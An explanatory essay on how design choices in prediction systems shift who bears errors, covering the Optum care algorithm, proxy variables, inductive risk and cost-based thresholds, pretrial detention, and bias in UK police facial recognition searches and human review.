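Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected for the program. The newly selected group accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of the illness among its patients, so the right choice depends on whether the program exists to save money or to treat sick people. This is strong evidence for the disputed claim that a designer's choices can determine who bears the errors. Society had created the difference in spending, but using spending to measure need turned it into a difference in who received help.

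Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. With a target the researchers suggested, which combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers and the manufacturer then began working on a better version for a future release. Soon after the study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators pressed UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum makes the product, to show that it did not discriminate or stop using it. The 84% reduction was measured on past records, so it doesn't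 establish how many hospitals changed their systems or how many more Black patients received care. Repairing this product also didn't change the others that predicted cost.

Better training targets are harder to find outside health care. A hospital can compare its bills with diagnoses and blood tests, but a police force can't simply retrain its model on true offending instead of arrests, because it has no record of the crimes that nobody reported.

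### Why deleting the protected trait doesn't work

The care algorithm was biased even though race was not among its inputs. Leaving out the protected trait is the most intuitive remedy, which Kusner and Loftus (2020) call "fairness through unawareness" in *The long road to fairer algorithms*. In 2019 the US housing department proposed to protect housing algorithms from some discrimination claims if they used neither protected traits nor close substitutes for them, but it dropped the language about algorithms from the final rule.

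Even when a model isn't given people's group membership, other inputs can act as *proxies* for it. Suppose a city pays a benefit to 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 40 people in each group are cheating. Past investigators watched group B closely and caught all 40 of its cheats, but caught only 20 in group A. The records therefore make group B look twice as dishonest.

The city trains a model on these records, leaving out each person's group but keeping their district. The north has 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, and the south has the reverse. The investigators recorded 16 + 8 = 24 frauds in the north, a rate of 2.4%, and 4 + 32 = 36 in the south, a rate of 3.6%. If the city investigates everyone with a score above 3%, it investigates everyone in the south, which includes 80% of group B and 20% of group A, although the two groups are equally honest.

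Deleting the group from the inputs helped, because with it the model would have flagged everyone in group B and nobody in group A. But deleting it helps less as the model gets more inputs. Suppose the form also asks about first language, which points to the right group 80% of the time, independently of the district. When both clues point to group B, the person belongs to it 94% of the time. When a third such clue agrees, the figure is over 98%.

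Other data can reveal which group a person belongs to even after someone deletes the field that records it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this *redundant encoding* and include it in a catalogue of discriminatory practices. They point out that Facebook could delete the fields for a user's sex and for whether the user is interested in men or women, and still fail to hide that someone is gay. An earlier study had predicted a man's sexual orientation from that of his male friends. The people who run a system may not know that the encoding exists.

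Designers could try to remove the proxies as well, but it is hard to know where to stop. Kusner and Loftus give the example of the number of previous offences in a parole decision. It is clearly relevant, but it also reflects which neighbourhoods the police patrolled and who felt pressure to plead guilty. If designers remove every input affected by past discrimination, they may have almost nothing left to predict with.

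Deleting group membership from the data can also make a model worse for the group the deletion was supposed to protect. In the heart attack example, the model made 35 more mistakes per 1,000 patients without each patient's sex, all of them about women. In the benefits example, the city can't tell that it caught only half of group A's cheats unless it knows who belongs to group A. Whoever checks the model needs that information, even if the city keeps it from the model itself.

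Dwork and colleagues propose that designers should instead define how similar any two people are for the task at hand, then require the system to treat similar people similarly. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could supply the definition, and admit that justifying it is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. Still, people can argue about a public definition, whereas deleting a column only makes the problem harder to find.

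### Does the model only mirror the world?

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview. The program imitated the decisions of earlier selectors and gave lower scores to women and to people with names that looked non-European. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, the defence was that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias that already existed. This was largely true, but it amounted to admitting that the earlier selectors had been biased. Britain's racial equality commission found that the school had discriminated.

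Other versions of the defence are more serious, because groups do differ in income, health and many other things, and a model that reflects such a difference accurately has not made a mistake. A diagram by Mitchell, Potash and Barocas, reproduced in Stoyanovich's *Responsible Data Science*, helps in judging accuracy by separating the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to the data. Unrepresentative samples and measurement errors make the data differ from the world as it is, which itself differs from a just world because of past injustice.

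The claim that a model only mirrors the world is therefore true when the data cover the right people, the recorded outcome is the one that matters, and the model predicts it equally well for everyone. It is false for a face recognition program that fails mainly because its developers had few pictures of dark-skinned people, since nothing in the world corresponds to its mistakes. It is also false in the benefits example, where the two groups cheated equally often. The American care algorithm reflected spending quite accurately, but hospitals used it to judge illness, which it predicted poorly.

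Even an accurate prediction doesn't determine what anyone should do about it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to score job seekers' prospects. Women, older people and disabled people got lower scores, which reduced their access to support. If Austrian employers were less willing to hire these people, the scores may have been accurate. But the service could have used the same scores to offer them more help, like a university that supports students predicted to struggle. To justify giving them less, the service needed a reason beyond the scores' accuracy, such as evidence that its courses did more good for people with better prospects.

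Barocas and Selbst also describe models that discriminate because they are "too good". Evolv, a company that helped employers predict which workers would soon quit, found that distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because many American cities are racially segregated, distance could also be closely related to race. No statistical test can determine how closely a predictor must be related to race before an employer should drop it, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it. Evolv gave up some accuracy by removing distance from its model, while other companies kept using it.

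## Why does the same error matter more in some uses than in others?

A program that recognises human shapes in camera images could turn on the lights when someone walks into an office, or tell a self-driving car when to brake. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson points out in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that 70% accuracy would be inconvenient but acceptable in the office, while the car would need to be nearly perfect. The program might be identical and make exactly the same mistakes in both places, but a pedestrian it overlooks may die, while an office worker can wave an arm to turn on the lights.

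An error rate alone doesn't show whether a system is good enough to use. Somebody also has to judge how bad each kind of mistake would be. Philosophers of science were arguing about who should make that judgment long before anyone used machine learning to make decisions about loans or bail.

### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't do their work without moral judgments, because that work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends "on how serious a mistake would be". Others had already reached Rudner's conclusion on weaker grounds, such as that scientists choose which problems to study and have prejudices. Critics could answer that the choice comes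 before the science starts and that good scientists try to keep their prejudices out of it.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If tests make each hypothesis 95% likely, that may be enough to ship the buckles, but nobody should sell a drug with a one in twenty chance of containing a lethal dose. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever put the question to themselves in that form.

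Carl Hempel later called this *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argues that scientists take such risks throughout their research, including when they record the data. Her main example is a study published in 1978 by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours on slides of the rats' organs. Experts assessed the female rats' liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and reached three different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists, working at the paper industry's request, couldn't agree and took majority votes.

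How a pathologist classifies borderline growths affects how dangerous dioxins look. Treating them all as harmless may lead regulators to permit too much pollution, while treating them all as cancer may make companies pay for unnecessary controls. Researchers often guard against such effects by hiding which animals received the chemical, but this couldn't fully work in the dioxin research because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers in other ways. The pathologists could therefore foresee how their decisions might affect regulation, and Douglas concludes that they had to consider the consequences of a mistake. Doctors who label images to train a medical AI system face the same problem, since the model will learn whatever they decide about the doubtful cases.

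Douglas argues that moral values affect how much doubt is tolerable, given what will happen if the judgment is wrong. They aren't evidence about what is on a pathologist's slide, so wanting stricter regulation doesn't justify her in seeing a tumour there.

### Costs inside the model

*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) applies this argument to models that sort cases into two classes, such as good and bad borrowers. Ordinary training minimizes the number of mistakes, which treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. Developers can instead assign a weight to each kind of error, so that training minimizes the weighted total.

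Suppose a bank is choosing between two models for approving loans. Model A would reject 60 people who would have repaid and accept 10 who will default. Model B would reject 20 who would have repaid and accept 30 who will default. B is more accurate, with 50 mistakes to A's 70. But if a default costs the bank five times as much as a lost customer, A's mistakes cost as much as 110 lost customers (60 + 5 × 10), and B's cost as much as 170 (20 + 5 × 30). A cautious bank should choose A, while a bank that mainly wants to grow may prefer B. A bank can't determine which of these priorities is right from its records of past loans.

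Choosing the most accurate model is also a value judgment, because it assumes that both types of error are equally harmful. That assumption is rarely true in medicine or criminal justice. But Karaca argues that once developers have chosen the test data and a measure of performance, checking how well a model's predictions match the data is purely factual.

In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) similarly argues that designers of programs that predict reoffending face trade-offs that reflect values, and that the results can affect some groups more than others. Johnson reads the dispute over COMPAS, the American reoffending score, in this way. On this reading, people who object most to its false positives are arguing that wrongly calling a Black defendant dangerous does so much harm that courts should demand more evidence first. Its defenders also argue from risk, because they fear that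 judges would be more biased without it.

Johnson also argues, more ambitiously, that even a preference for simple models brings in social and political values. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, considers this inference hasty, because simplicity can have a purely factual justification. Under certain assumptions, a model from a simpler class comes with a better guarantee of accuracy on new cases. But Sterkenburg agrees that engineers inevitably make some choices that the pursuit of accuracy doesn't settle. The argument from inductive risk doesn't depend on this dispute, because it requires only that models make mistakes and that the mistakes have consequences.

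### From costs to a threshold

If a model gives a probability, the costs of the two errors determine the threshold above which someone should act on it. Let *p* be the probability that a person has the predicted trait, C(FP) the cost of a false positive and C(FN) the cost of a false negative. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(FP). Not acting is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C(FN). Acting is the better choice when

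(1 − *p*) × C(FP) < *p* × C(FN).

Adding *p* × C(FP) to both sides gives C(FP) < *p* × (C(FP) + C(FN)), and therefore

***p* > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).**

The table below shows a score of 0.3 in three different uses. The harm values are only illustrative, and the smaller one in each row is set at 1.

| Use | C(FP) | C(FN) | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting | Better choice |
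|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a film | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Don't suggest it |
| Ordering a follow-up scan for cancer | 1 | 50 | about 0.02 | 0.7 | 15 | Order the scan |
| Detaining someone before trial | 10 | 1 | about 0.91 | 7 | 0.3 | Release the person |

If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as scanning a healthy person, a 30% chance of cancer is far more than enough to justify a scan. But a 30% chance of reoffending is nowhere near enough to justify detention if jailing someone needlessly is ten times as bad as releasing someone who then offends. The probability needed to justify acting depends only on the ratio between the two harms, so it would be the same if both were a thousand times worse.

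The calculation also works in reverse, from a threshold to the relative harm of the two errors. A threshold *t* is right only if a false negative is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false positive. Ana, the benefit applicant in Leeds, scored 12% for fraud when the threshold was 10%. That threshold makes sense only if paying one fraudster is nine times as bad as wrongly stopping one honest applicant. At 5% the figure would be 19 times, and at 20% it would be four. Whoever chose the threshold took a position on this ratio, perhaps without noticing. Some organisations flag as many cases as their staff can handle, so the implied value they place on an honest applicant's time and money depends on how many staff they have.

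Deriving a threshold requires the costs of both errors. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, test language models on this. In one case, a student has failed every course so far and may drop out. Giving support to a student who doesn't need it costs 100, and failing to support one who then drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. Another version omits the cost of unnecessary support and mentions instead that the support takes about 45 minutes to arrange. The right response is then to estimate the probability of dropping out, point out the missing cost and decline to decide. A deployer who has never asked what a wrongful refusal does to an applicant is also missing a cost, but will usually have set a threshold anyway.

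The formula treats the score as an accurate probability, which it may not be. It also assumes that a correct decision does no harm and that the same mistake harms everyone equally. These last two assumptions matter little when the decision is about a film, but they can be badly wrong when it is about jail or rent.

### What raises the stakes

*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) compares three uses of a program that scores pupils' writing. A slightly wrong score hardly matters on ungraded homework, where the program only gives feedback. A wrong score on a school assignment can change a pupil's ranking for the year, and on a national exam it can keep someone out of university. Lawmakers make similar comparisons when they draw up lists of high-risk uses, and some tests of language models weight each error by its severity.

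A loss is also worse if nobody can reverse it. A wrongly refused loan may do little lasting damage if the bank reconsiders a week later, but Angela Lipps can't get back the six months she spent in jail after a false face match. Appealing can make a loss temporary, but only for people who manage to do it. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs an applicant £1,000 if it stands, and £100 in delay if she appeals and wins. If every wrongly refused applicant appeals successfully, the average loss is £100. If only one in five does, it is £820. A formal right of appeal may therefore not reduce the harm much, as in Michigan, where the fraud notices often didn't reach people.

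People can also protect themselves if they are free to avoid a system. Tan and colleagues give the example of choosing a human agent over a customer service chatbot that may misunderstand how they speak. They worry about automated agents that replace staff in essential services and understand only the standard form of a language, because the people who most need those services may speak another variety. Someone who needs welfare can't get it from another provider.

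The number of people affected changes how much checking is worthwhile, but not the threshold. If twice as many people apply, both kinds of error double and their ratio stays the same. But an analysis that costs £50,000 and saves each applicant an average of £1 is worth paying for if the system handles a million people, and not if it handles 1,000.

Small losses can also add up. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024), in *Algorithmic decision-making*, ask when the stakes of an automated decision are high enough to give someone a right to an explanation, and they consider decisions that matter little individually but a lot together. A delivery app that wrongly ranks a driver slightly too low might cost him £4 a day, or £1,000 over 250 working days. Anyone who assessed each day's ranking separately would classify the system as low-stakes and never examine it.

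### When the person has less to lose

The same mistake can do much more damage to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose two people each wrongly lose £200 in a month when one has £4,000 to live on and the other has £400. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that each halving of income reduces wellbeing by the same amount. On that assumption, the loss is more than 13 times as bad for the poorer person. Even this may be too low, because it leaves out later effects such as late fees or eviction if the poorer person misses the rent, which the richer person could probably pay from savings.

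The right threshold depends on how much a wrongful stop harms the applicant. A 10% threshold implies that a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a wrongful stop. If being stopped is three times as bad for Ana as for the typical applicant, the right threshold for her is 3/(3 + 9) = 25%, and she should have received her advance. Applicants for an emergency payment are short of money almost by definition, so officials with secure salaries may easily underestimate how much a refusal harms an applicant.

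Equal error rates don't guarantee equal harm. If a model wrongly flags 7% of the honest people in each of two groups, but a false flag does three times as much damage in one of them, that group suffers three times the harm per honest member. Drawing on the philosopher Clinton Castro, Johnson argues that because Black Americans already suffer disproportionate harm in the criminal justice system, a full assessment of risk has to include the additional harm that a false high-risk label does to them.

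A deployer can make the mistake less harmful instead of setting different thresholds for different people, which could itself be unfair or unlawful. DWP could, for example, pay part of an advance while staff check the claim. It would lose some money to fraud, but an honest applicant would be much less likely to lose her home.

### How bad is a month in jail?

The detention example treated one error as ten times as harmful as the other to keep the arithmetic easy. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to measure the actual harms in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022). American law allows courts to detain people who haven't been convicted if the benefit to public safety outweighs the loss of liberty, but it doesn't specify how to compare the two.

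Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a certain time in jail. By varying the crime and the length of time, they could estimate how long a jail stay people consider as bad as, for example, a robbery. They call the method "Rawlsian cost-benefit analysis", after the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed judging the rules of a society as if one didn't know one's place in it. Respondents have to imagine both harms happening to themselves, whereas someone asked only about public safety may give little thought to the person jailed.

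Stevenson and Mayson's framework also corrects a simplification in the threshold formula. A month in jail harms the detainee even if he would have committed a crime, and they argue that the law doesn't permit anyone to discount that harm, because he hasn't been convicted. Let D be the harm of detention and V the harm of the crime it might prevent. Detention does more good than harm only if *p* × V > D, or *p* > D/V. If a month in jail is half as bad as the crime, the probability that the person will commit it during that month must be above 50%. If the two are equally bad, even certainty isn't enough, because detention would do as much harm as it prevents.

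Respondents considered even short stays in jail very harmful. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing risk assessment tool can identify them. They also conclude that preventing crime can't justify detaining nearly as many people as American courts do.

Surveys of this kind ask about hypothetical choices, and people who have never been jailed or robbed may misjudge how bad either is. The comparison also leaves out some effects on other people, such as a detainee's children or neighbours who feel less safe. And it won't persuade anyone who thinks that locking up an unconvicted person is wrong whatever the benefits. Still, courts that detain people on grounds of risk already weigh these harms against each other, and rough evidence is better than none. Anyone defending present practice on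 these terms would need to show that the respondents greatly exaggerated how bad jail is or greatly underestimated how bad crime is.

### Should modellers leave the values to someone else?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's starting point. He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it. Karaca recounts Jeffrey's example of a polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor must decide whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a monkey.

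Suppose a vaccine is 99% likely to be safe. If a doctor thinks that injecting a dangerous vaccine is 1,000 times as bad as withholding a safe one, she should use it only if the probability that it is safe is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. She should therefore wait. If a vet thinks it is only ten times as bad, his threshold is about 91%, and he can go ahead. A scientist who called the vaccine safe would mislead the doctor, and one who called it unsafe would mislead the vet, but both can use the probability.

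The objection seems to fit risk scores very well. As Johnson notes, a judge could use the same COMPAS score to decide who gets bail or who gets help to stay out of trouble, and a mistake does much less harm in the second case. In the company's guide for practitioners, the assessment is the first of five steps, and practitioners are responsible for the interpretation and planning. So perhaps a modeller is responsible for giving the court an accurate probability, and the court is responsible for the ethics.

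Rudner had anticipated this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and could be wrong about that too. Defenders of Jeffrey answer that being 30% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. This seems right, and Rudner's reply isn't convincing on its own. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but maintains that scientists who advise governments must still make value judgments for practical reasons.

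Douglas's better reply is that researchers make many of the risky choices before they calculate the probability. A regulator who receives an estimate of the danger of dioxins doesn't learn how the pathologists classified the doubtful slides, and therefore can't allow for those decisions. The American care algorithm had the same problem. A hospital that moved the threshold couldn't undo the choice to predict spending, because the algorithm would still have ranked the patients in the same order.

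Jeffrey's division of labour also requires somebody to receive the probability and weigh the consequences of error, and often nobody does. Some models output only a yes or a no. DWP's staff don't see Ana's score, so part of the weighing is already built into the threshold that determines whether they review her claim. Johnson grants for the sake of argument that a program could calculate probabilities without value judgments, but replies that this would exempt few systems in use, because most go on to classify people. She also cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings even when the judges are formally free to ignore the scores.

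Jeffrey's objection still has force, because the people who build a model may know very little about how others will use it. If they build their own guesses about the harm of each kind of error into its training, a court or hospital can't easily see or change them. It is usually better to keep those guesses out of the probability estimate and let whoever deploys the model set the threshold openly, though that person then has to find out how much harm the errors do. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue against a recent defender of value-free science that no formal method can resolve such trade-offs. Jeffrey's objection is therefore a better reason to leave the value judgment to the deployer than to think anyone can avoid it.

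Some philosophers think that stakes affect even what a person may reasonably believe. In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at a Washington club, where a woman took him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Suppose nearly all the other Black men in the building were attendants, so her guess was statistically good. Rima Basu, Sarah Moss and Renée Bolinger defend versions of *moral encroachment*, the view that because such a mistake wrongs the other person, the woman needed stronger evidence to be justified in believing that Franklin was an attendant or taking it for granted. Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that only evidence can justify a belief, and that the moral fault lies elsewhere, for instance in careless reasoning or in how the person acts. A deployer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because stopping a payment or detaining a defendant is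 an action, and both sides agree that the stakes matter when someone decides whether to act.

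## How do settings, users and repetition change who is harmed?

An organisation that buys a finished model still strongly influences whom the model's mistakes harm, because it sets the threshold and its staff decide how far to trust the output. Part of this problem is what Suresh and Guttag call *deployment bias*, the use of a model in ways its developers didn't intend. For example, some courts have used scores that predict reoffending to help set sentence lengths. Developers usually test a model on its own, so their tests can't show what happens once a judge or police officer acts on the results.

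### A police search of 19 million photographs

British police forces share a database with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. When an officer searches it for an unknown suspect's face, Cognitec's software gives each photograph a similarity score and lists the closest ones above a threshold. A trained operator looks through the list and passes any convincing match to the investigating officer. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

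A similarity score of 0.8 doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person. If it did, the police could set a threshold by weighing the two kinds of error. Instead, someone first has to measure how often each threshold leads to a mistake, and the Home Office asked the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to do this. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests that used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The researchers searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, which included equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people.

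In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the same volunteer, so the researchers could count how often the software found it. In another 3,914 searches, the database contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any match the software returned was a false positive.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
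| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The software produced no false positives at a setting of 0.9, but at 0.8 it produced some, nearly all in searches for Asian and Black people. The false positive rate of 5.5% for Black people was an average of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The rate for White women was 0.1%, so a search for a Black woman was almost 100 times as likely to return the wrong person.

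Lowering the threshold also brings less and less benefit. When it was lowered from 0.9 to 0.85, the software found another 5.5 of every 100 people who were in the database, and its false positive rate rose only to 0.2%. When it was lowered from 0.8 to 0.75, the software found another 0.5 of every 100, and the false positive rate rose from 2.7% to 13.1%. On these figures, going below 0.8 would be hard to justify, and 0.85 looks like a much better compromise.

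The strictest setting, 0.9, also worked better for some groups than others, finding 97.9% of the Asian volunteers, 91.3% of the White ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. A missed match may benefit a guilty suspect, but police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, whose families would want a match.

### Who is exposed

A false match puts people whose photographs are already in the database at risk. It doesn't harm the person in the search picture, who may benefit if guilty. Suppose a Black woman with no police record steals a phone on camera. The software can only return lookalikes, most of them also Black women. One might be someone police arrested by mistake years ago and never charged.

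This risk extends to people whose custody photographs police should have deleted. Inspectors found in November 2026 that police had kept such photographs, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article.

Repeated searches increase the risk. At 25,000 searches a month, the software can compare a woman's photograph with about 300,000 search pictures a year. If each comparison had a one in ten million chance of wrongly putting her on a list, her chance of being wrongly listed at least once would be about 3% over a year and 26% over ten years. The real chance depends on the threshold, how ordinary her face is and whom the police are looking for.

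The laboratory examined the last of these factors by recalculating its results for different mixes of searches, with the threshold at 0.7. When all the groups were searched for equally often, Black women made up 37% of the wrong people at the top of the list and White men 4%. When the mix of searches matched that of the people police arrest, Black women made up 9% and White men 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

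This is true of the totals, but it could give the wrong impression of the risk in each search. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, Black women were only about 1% of the people arrested and White men were 69%. Black women were therefore about 20 times as likely as White men to come top of the list by mistake, relative to how often police searched for them. The ratio would differ in the real database, which doesn't contain equal numbers of photographs from each group.

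### A stricter threshold, for one month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey use internal documents to describe the response. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered them to raise the threshold, which according to the documents "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex. But the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that the results were now of little use, and the council reversed the change the following month.

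It isn't clear how many good leads the police lost when the share of searches producing a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Out of every 1,000 searches, 420 stopped producing one. If nine in ten of those had pointed only to the wrong people, the stricter setting removed 42 good leads and 378 bad ones. If half had been right, it removed 210 good leads. The laboratory results suggest that most were bad, since even a threshold of 0.9 missed only about 8% of true matches. However, the volunteers' photographs were sharp and well framed, and a blurred picture from a security camera may get a low score even when it shows the right person. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test one, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

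The complaint that the stricter threshold made the tool less effective may have been right, but a count of potential matches can't establish it, because the count includes innocent lookalikes as well as correct identifications. Police could have settled the question by following up a few hundred of the lost leads and counting how many were correct.

Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use. The Home Office has said that at the police's setting, the software found over 99% of true matches in the tests. In the laboratory's figures, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the large disparities appear. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that, according to the inspectors, 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned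 at least one possible match. If that figure covers the same system, the police had probably not returned to the stricter setting.

It is also unclear who was supposed to decide. The Home Office, which provides the system, commissioned the tests so that the police forces using it could check that they were meeting their equality duties, according to a minister's answer to MPs recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025). But the Home Office issues no guidance on setting thresholds, according to another answer in the same record. Each side could therefore see part of the problem as the other's responsibility.

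Outside scrutiny came late. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2025). The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, but the Home Office did not publish it until that December. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about the bias about a week before issuing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which it called the delay "disappointing". The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the technology appeared to have gone into use without adequate safeguards.

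The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. It planned to test the algorithm in operation early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it expected the system to become operational that year. But in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office said that forces would be able to roll out the new algorithm "from next year", which means 2027 at the earliest.

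The new algorithm may not solve the problem by itself. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests, the algorithm is highly accurate at some settings, with no significant difference between groups. But the old algorithm also had a setting with no false positives in the tests. The police can change the new algorithm's settings as a matter of operational policy, so they could again choose a lower threshold to get more leads.

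### Does a human check remove the bias?

The Home Office's main defence is that the software doesn't decide anything. Both the operator and the investigating officer must look at a possible match, treat it as intelligence and seek other evidence before acting. The department says these safeguards were in place before the tests. As of November 2025, police forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw.

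This defence deserves to be taken seriously, because an innocent person loses very little if an operator glances at her photograph and moves on. The laboratory did not test the operators, so its false positive rates don't measure how often people are wrongly suspected. But the absence of reported arrests is weak evidence that the checks work, because it depends on police noticing and reporting their own mistakes, and nobody knows how many innocent people they questioned. Two months after that date, a search of stored photographs contributed to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man.

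The inspectors' findings further weaken the defence. Bot Mutiny quotes them as saying that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". They also found that some investigators did too little to corroborate a match, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases, and that some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. This is deployment bias, because some officers used the software's suggestions as proof when it was built to suggest leads.

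Disparities may remain even when operators catch most wrong matches. At a threshold of 0.8, a search wrongly returned someone for 9.9% of Black women and 0.1% of White women. If operators reject 90% of wrong matches in both groups, the rates fall to 0.99% and 0.01%. A tenth as many innocent people then come under suspicion, but Black women are still 99 times as likely as White women to be wrongly matched. Even if operators accepted every wrong match for White women, they would have to reject about 99% of those for Black women to equalise the rates.

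There is also reason to doubt that operators reject anything like 90%. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of similar faces that software had chosen from a passport database, and asked them to find the person shown in another photograph. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces. The task is difficult partly because the software has already removed everyone who doesn't look like the person in the photograph. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so it matters a lot what "trained operator" means in practice.

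People can also add their own bias when they use a score. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked online workers to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw a computer's risk score. It improved their predictions, but they would have done better by copying it, and they were poor at judging how accurate either they or the computer had been. The score also tended to raise their predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

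*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people readily followed biased AI recommendations in hiring. Its 528 participants chose between equally qualified job candidates whose race was apparent from their names and the groups they belonged to. Participants who worked alone, or with a simulated AI that had no racial preference, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants chose the candidates it preferred up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but this fell far short of removing the effect.

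Neither experiment used real judges or recruiters, and nobody went to jail or lost a job because of the answers. A manager who has to work with the person she hires may pay more attention. Studies of professionals at work are more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a risk score and decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they didn't know about the fault. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared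 with the 9% gap that occurred in practice.

The call workers could notice when a score looked wrong because they had heard the caller's allegations, while the algorithm relied on administrative records. A police operator comparing two photographs has little to go on except the resemblance that led the software to choose them. This suggests that human review is most useful when the reviewer has independent information, such as where a suspect was at the time of the crime. It also helps if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree.

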